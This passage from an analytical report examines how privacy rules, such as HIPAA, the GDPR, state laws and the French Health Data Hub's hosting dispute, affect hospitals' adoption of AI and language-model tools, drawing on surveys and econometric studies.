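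Hospitals can also overstate privacy as a reason, because protecting patients is a more respectable explanation than having no budget or having leaders who don't understand the technology. The staff survey contains a hint of this. Respondents named regulatory concerns more often for the health care system in general (64.2%) than for their own institution (50.0%), but they named cost less often for the system (43.2%) than for their own institution (54.1%). People may cite regulation more readily when they are not describing their own workplace.

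Some objections raised as privacy concerns may be about something else. In *Investigating expectations and needs regarding the use of large language models*, a survey at Bavarian university clinics, physicians worried most about diagnoses from a "black box", then about outsourcing health care to large technology companies, and only third about data security and privacy. Someone who dislikes depending on an American company has good reason to cite the GDPR in a committee meeting, because it carries more weight than a personal preference. An in-house model might satisfy that person, but a more generous contract would not. In the same survey, 77 respondents (64%) thought their institution was not adequately equipped for language models, a problem that a change in privacy law would mostly not solve.

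Physicians' privacy concerns also depend on who supplies the tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 71% were somewhat or very concerned about patient privacy when using tools from outside their institution, compared with 42% for tools their institution provided or sponsored. Assurance of data privacy from their own practice and record vendor was important to 86%, and validated safety and efficacy to 88%. These percentages are a weak guide to priorities, however, because a majority rated 19 of the 21 listed factors as important.

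When Idnay and colleagues asked research institutions what drawbacks they had observed since implementing generative AI, data security was the most common answer (53%). Some respondents had nothing in production yet, so part of this figure must reflect concern rather than experience. All but one of the 36 respondents were nevertheless using language models, 23 in a private cloud and 23 on their own servers. Respondents who had chosen commercial models mentioned an existing BAA with a major cloud company as an advantage. For these institutions, HIPAA's paperwork gave existing suppliers an advantage but did not rule out the cloud.

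Surveys can also understate the effect of privacy rules. Hospitals may call a product "immature" because its maker won't sign a BAA or can't show a C5 attestation, and they may report the cost of a security review under "financial concerns". Surveys miss projects that staff never proposed because they assumed the lawyers would refuse.

### Diagnostic software and language models

Most of these surveys treat AI as a single category. Poon and colleagues covered 37 uses, including sepsis warnings, image reading and cash forecasting, but their respondents ranked obstacles for all of them together. The complaint that tools are immature probably applies to some uses much more than others. Among health systems working on each type of use, 53% reported a high degree of success with AI for clinical documentation, compared with 38% for predicting patients' risks and 19% for diagnosis.

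Chart summaries, which use much more of the record than a scribe does, were at an early stage. Of the 42 health systems that answered, 30 were developing or piloting summaries of inpatient charts, three had deployed them in limited areas and none had deployed them fully. Language models have improved a lot since autumn 2024, so tool quality may no longer be the top-ranked barrier to this use. Diagnostic software also raises device regulation questions that a summarizing tool may avoid, so a survey that combines the two will tend to overstate the legal obstacles to drafting a letter.

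### How much of the record a scribe sends

A hospital that has adopted a scribe has agreed to let a supplier process recorded conversations, which is a real privacy decision. It has not necessarily agreed to send years of notes. The national survey allows a rough comparison, though the last column is an inference from what each task requires:

| Use of generative AI in 2025 | Share of US hospitals | Patient text the task needs |
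|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes from consultations | 73% | One conversation |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% | Notes on one visit or stay |
| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 42% | The message, and perhaps part of the chart |
| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% | Notes from the whole stay |
| Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% | Recent notes |
| Chart summaries for patients arriving from other care | 26% | Possibly a long history |

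Hospitals have adopted scribes about twice as often as tools that draw on the records of a full hospital stay. HIPAA requires a BAA for a cloud service in either case, so that requirement alone can't explain the difference. The minimum-necessary standard may explain a little of it, but the tools' quality and the difficulty of connecting them to the record are at least as likely to matter.

The 34% figure is probably the best available indication of how many American hospitals send clinical notes to an outside model. Of the hospitals that generate discharge summaries with AI, 67% use only their record vendor's tool, and in Groningen such a tool sent the notes to a model on Microsoft's cloud. Some of the other hospitals may run a model in-house. The questionnaire did not cover where the model runs, how much of the chart it receives or whether the provider keeps a copy.

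## Studies that try to measure the effect of privacy rules

When hospitals say in surveys that regulation holds them back, they are guessing what they would have done under other rules. Researchers can't check these guesses with a survey, because they can't observe the same hospital at the same time with and without the rule.

To measure the effect of a privacy rule, researchers need to compare similar hospitals under different rules, before and after one of the rules changes. Economists call this method difference in differences. Suppose that 30% of hospitals in each of two states use a tool, and that one state then relaxes its privacy law. Two years later, 70% of hospitals use the tool in that state and 55% in the other. The 40-point rise in the first state overstates the effect of the change, because use also rose 25 points in the state that kept its law. The estimated effect is the difference,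 15 points, which is right only if use would have followed the same path in both states without the change.

HIPAA covers almost every American hospital, so researchers can't measure its effect by comparing those hospitals. They have instead used differences between state privacy laws and the introduction of the GDPR in Europe.

### State privacy laws and electronic records

Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, studied whether state privacy laws slowed the spread of electronic medical records. Such laws could speed adoption by making patients more willing to accept electronic records, or slow it by giving hospitals less reason to buy systems whose data they could not easily share. Miller and Tucker found that laws restricting hospitals' release of health information cut adoption by more than 24%.

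Miller and Tucker (2008) describe the method in a draft of the same paper. By 2002, about half the states had laws requiring hospitals to keep patient information confidential and restricting its disclosure to outsiders without the patient's express authorization. The researchers checked which of 2,910 hospitals had installed an electronic record system, or were installing one, by 2005.

In a direct comparison, hospitals in states with a privacy law were very slightly more likely to have electronic records than hospitals in states without one. But well-organized, prosperous patients might both lobby for privacy laws and use hospitals that buy a lot of technology, which would hide any reduction in adoption caused by the laws.

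To get around this, Miller and Tucker needed an instrument, a variable that made a privacy law more likely but had no other connection with hospital computing. They used the share of residents who had joined the national Do Not Call list, which blocks telemarketing, and each state's legislative resistance to Real ID, a federal scheme for checking driver's license applicants. When they counted only the differences in law that these measures predicted, the result reversed. The draft's estimates of the reduction range from 24% to about 30%, depending on the model.

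Their explanation is that an electronic record system is worth more when neighboring hospitals have one too. In states without a hospital privacy law, each additional hospital in the area with electronic records made another hospital about 7% more likely to adopt them. In states with a privacy law, they detected no such effect. They ran the same test on monitoring software for intensive care units, whose data hospitals rarely share, and found no clear effect of privacy laws on its adoption, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

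The 24% estimate depends heavily on the instruments. People who dislike telemarketers may also distrust electronic records, and a hospital might hold back because of its patients' views and not because of the law. The draft's main estimate is also statistically weak, since chance alone could produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if the laws had no effect. The draft also relies mostly on data from a single year, 2005. The published version may be more reliable. Health Imaging's news summary of the *Management Science* paper gives the reduction as 11% per three-year period, which suggests that the final analysis made more use of changes over time. But there were few changes to use, as the draft counts only 19 changes in state law from 1996 on, of which 15 weakened protection.

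### Consent rules with and without funding

Miller and Tucker treated all hospital privacy laws as equivalent, but Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016) distinguished between them in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*. They studied health information exchanges, organizations that let separate hospitals and practices share patients' records. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 on whether each local health care market had an exchange planned or operating, and compared states with different laws on incentives and patient privacy.

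Privacy laws without incentives reduced the number of health information exchanges. But among states that offered incentives, only those that also required patients' consent saw a net increase in working exchanges. Exchanges in these states also reported fewer problems with patients' privacy concerns, according to the Mendoza College of Business, where Adjerid taught.

One plausible explanation is that the incentives helped pay for the work a consent rule creates, such as collecting signatures and recording refusals, while the rule itself settled an argument that might otherwise have stalled the project. Acquisti concluded that researchers should not treat regulation as a "binary, yes/no variable".

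The study observed markets every six months, which is an advantage over observing them once. Its main weakness is that states chose their own laws. A state that passed both incentives and a consent rule probably had officials working hard to get exchanges running, and their efforts may account for part of the increase. The existence of an exchange also doesn't show how many records passed through it.

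### The GDPR and firms' use of the cloud

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) is the largest of these studies and covers firms in general. It uses monthly records from one of the biggest cloud companies on how much data customers stored and how much computing they bought. The study compares 37,304 firms that used data centers only in Europe or only in the United States, matched by industry and earlier cloud use. The comparison runs from July 2015 to March 2020, and the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

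The two groups had followed parallel trends before May 2018. Two years later, European firms stored about 26% less data and used about 15% less computing than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms. These are relative declines, so a European firm could have stored more data than before and still fallen behind.

Demirer and colleagues then estimated how large a price rise would have caused the same behavior. On average the GDPR acted like a 22% increase in the cost of data. It had little effect on firms' total costs because storage is a small part of them:

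| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services other than software | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

Hospitals would fall under services. A hospital with variable costs of €500 million a year would pay about €800,000 more if it resembled the average service firm. Its increase could be larger because health data carry stricter duties than hotel bookings, or smaller because hospitals are large employers and larger firms had smaller increases.

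The cloud records do not cover what a firm keeps on its own servers, so if European firms reacted to the GDPR by moving data in-house, the study would count this as a reduction. Demirer and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at start-ups, which seldom have their own servers. This is reassuring for the average firm but much less so for hospitals, which often have large server rooms. The sample also leaves out firms that used data centers on both continents, and the estimates do not count any benefits of privacy. One of the four researchers works for Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

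European firms already had to follow privacy law before 2018, under an older directive that each country applied in its own way. The study therefore measures the effect of making the rules stricter, not of having rules at all.

### Applying these results to language models

None of the three studies is about language models, and their data end in 2005, 2009 and 2020. Whether their results apply to language models depends on why the rules had an effect in each case.

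In Miller and Tucker's study, the laws reduced the benefit of sharing records with other hospitals. A hospital that uses a model to summarize its own notes gets the same benefit whether or not neighboring hospitals do the same. In this respect the tool is more like the intensive care software, on which the laws had no clear effect. Unlike that software, it sends records to an outside company, though HIPAA rarely requires the patient's authorization for this. The 24% is therefore not a good estimate of how much privacy rules reduce hospitals' adoption of AI.

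The GDPR study is more relevant because it concerns the cloud. Firms cut their computing as well as their data storage, although the GDPR did not directly make computing more expensive. Demirer and colleagues found that firms can't easily substitute data and computing for each other, so a firm that keeps less data has less to compute on. A hospital that deleted old notes to comply with the GDPR would likewise have less for a model to search. A rule that makes storing data more expensive should still push hospitals toward services that keep no copy, and so change how they use a model more than whether they use one.

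Germany may allow a direct test. North Rhine-Westphalia dropped its special rules on hospital data in July 2025, and most other states kept theirs. Researchers could ask hospitals in several states when they first sent patient text to an outside model, and compare the change in North Rhine-Westphalia with the change elsewhere. A study needs nearly 400 hospitals in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points in a single comparison, and most German states have fewer hospitals than that. Section 393 applies in every state, so the test would measure only the effect of the state rules.

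### The French Health Data Hub

The dates of one delay in France are known, although it concerns a research database. The Health Data Hub (officially the Plateforme des données de santé) is a public body created by a law of July 2019 to give researchers access to health data without patients' names. One of its central tasks was to hold its own copy of the main national database and supply extracts to research projects, but in spring 2026 it still had no copy. The database combines health insurance claims with hospital billing data for the whole population.

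The obstacle was that the platform has run on Microsoft Azure since 2019, and critics objected, as in Germany, that American authorities could demand the data. In 2020 the French data protection authority, CNIL, asked that only companies under the exclusive jurisdiction of the EU host the platform, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. The government promised that year to leave Microsoft, but *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026) describes the promise as not honored. In February 2021 the national health insurer, which holds the database, objected that the legal conditions for the transfer did not seem to exist. Its board refused to hand over a copy as long as the platform used Azure, according to the record of a 2021 hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament.

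In January 2022 the platform withdrew its request for CNIL's permission to host the database. Marchand-Arvier, Allassonnière and colleagues (2023), in *Fédérer les acteurs de l'écosystème pour libérer l'utilisation secondaire des données*, a report commissioned by three ministers, attribute the withdrawal to the legal risks of an American host and the political sensitivity of the question. Legal doubt and caution, backed by a regulator's stated preference, therefore stopped the transfer. The law has since become firmer. Since May 2024 a statute has required sensitive public data of this kind to be held by a "sovereign" host, one protected from the reach of foreign law, but in February 2026 the decree to implement it was more than a year overdue.

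The platform then changed its plans more than once. Laurent Vilboeuf, its acting director, described the changes under oath in March 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 6*, 2026). The government had first chosen a stopgap, a separate copy of the insurer's database on other software. The platform sought bids for it in July 2025 but dropped it after concluding that a full move would take about as long and cost less. Philippe Latombe, who is challenging the US adequacy decision in court, chaired the hearing.

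On April 23, 2026, the Plateforme des données de santé (2026) announced that it had chosen the French cloud company Scaleway. It expected to manage its own copy of the main database between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The platform's *Relevé de décisions* (2026), the record of its May 7 general assembly, gives the same dates for the first stage. Its roadmap from mid-2026, *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (2026), still lists the migration among projects in analysis or development. If the platform keeps to its schedule, it will have the copy about five years after the withdrawn request and nearly six after the insurer's objection.

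The dispute held up one important function but did not stop the platform's work. Plateforme des données de santé supported 233 research projects in 2025, 169 of which planned to use its technical platform, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Researchers could still get extracts from the main database through the insurer. Vilboeuf told parliament that about 30 projects had finished and produced results.

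The length of the delay in this case depended on the supply of acceptable hosts as well as on the objection to Microsoft, so the case is a mixed example of the effect of privacy rules. The platform could have ended the dispute earlier by moving to a European host, but in its view French and European services had only recently come close to meeting its security requirements. In April 2026, Scaleway still lacked some of the security features the platform needed. A hospital that wants a model to draft letters has a much easier task than a body that wants to host the records of 67 million people. Several German hospitals could also, in principle, use the same cloud contract that one of them had already examined.

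The platform has found one way for language model research to avoid the problem. In April 2025 it launched PARTAGES, a project with 20 hospitals, ten research teams and two companies, including the French AI developer Mistral. More than 120 doctors wrote or reviewed over 6,000 medical reports about fictional patients, and anyone may reuse the reports without seeking permission. Invented reports are useful for building and testing models, but a hospital still has to send real notes when it uses a model in care.

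### Measuring how long approval takes

In France, anyone who wants to link health databases for research normally needs an opinion from a scientific and ethics committee and an authorization from CNIL. France is one of the few European countries that still require such prior authorization. Marchand-Arvier and colleagues found that both bodies had kept their delays broadly under control, though applicants still saw the procedure as long and complex.

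The next step, signing the contract with the insurer and receiving the data, took longer, at 10 to 12 months on average. The median time rose by 56% from 2020 to 2022, and some applicants gave up. Part of the rise reflects higher demand and more complex requests. The insurer delivered data to 35 projects in 2018 and 165 in 2023.

The hosting dispute probably lengthened the queue, because the platform was supposed to take over this work from the insurer and couldn't without its own copy. There is no way to tell by how much, because nobody knows how quickly the platform would have handled the same requests, and there is no similar country with an undisputed host to compare. Even Marchand-Arvier, who made resolving the hosting question a precondition for progress, considered the report's other recommendations far more important.

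When the platform finally chose its new host, it took two and a half months, even with more than 350 technical requirements. It bought through a public purchasing catalog that had already settled the terms with several cloud companies. Hospitals may save time in the same way by buying through an existing contract with a cloud provider.

Comparable figures for hospital AI would require the same dates from many projects. Duke's reviews delayed the general launch of its chart tool by at most about four months, but one hospital's timetable is weak evidence of the typical wait. A group of hospitals could record when staff first asked for a tool, when the privacy review began and ended, when the contract was signed and when the tool went live. They would also need to record what each project was waiting for at every stage, to distinguish a month spent repairing the link to the record system from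 a month spent arguing over a data processing agreement.

### Whether strict rules can help adoption

Supporters of strict rules argue that people share data more willingly when they trust the protections, so a rule that slows one project may make later ones possible. This is plausible. In a 2005 poll that Miller and Tucker cite, Americans split almost evenly on whether the benefits of electronic records outweighed the privacy risks, and 70% were concerned about privacy. A law that reassured some of the doubters could have made hospitals' work easier.

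Adjerid and colleagues provide the best evidence that privacy rules can raise adoption by reassuring people. In states with both consent rules and incentives, exchanges grew in number and reported less trouble over privacy. Privacy laws without incentives had the opposite effect. Miller and Tucker also found that privacy laws reduced adoption, so any reassurance the laws gave was outweighed in the states they studied.

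The French dispute supports the argument with the opposite case, in which doubts about protection kept the holder of the data from sharing it. Vilboeuf testified that the dispute over Azure had damaged relations with the platform's partners, and that the choice of Microsoft had quickly become a handicap because of the worry it caused. Choosing a sovereign host from the beginning might have avoided this, if one had been good enough. A better host would not remove all the mistrust, however. Marchand-Arvier and colleagues also describe hospitals and researchers who feared losing scientific credit or income from their databases, and who wanted to keep control of what they regarded as "their" data.

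Patients' willingness matters less for a hospital's own use of a language model than it did for the American exchanges, because the hospital seldom needs their consent. Trust matters more among the people who do have a say, such as the hospital's board, doctors and staff representatives. Patients' trust also matters directly for AI scribes in England, where a patient can refuse the recording. A practice could easily test whether stronger protection makes patients more willing by counting refusals before and after giving them a clearer promise to delete their recordings.

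France will soon have a larger test, because the platform plans to link the main database to 22 others held by hospitals, cancer centers and public agencies. If these institutions hand over copies faster once Scaleway hosts the data, the rule that forced the move will have brought the platform some benefit as well as years of delay.
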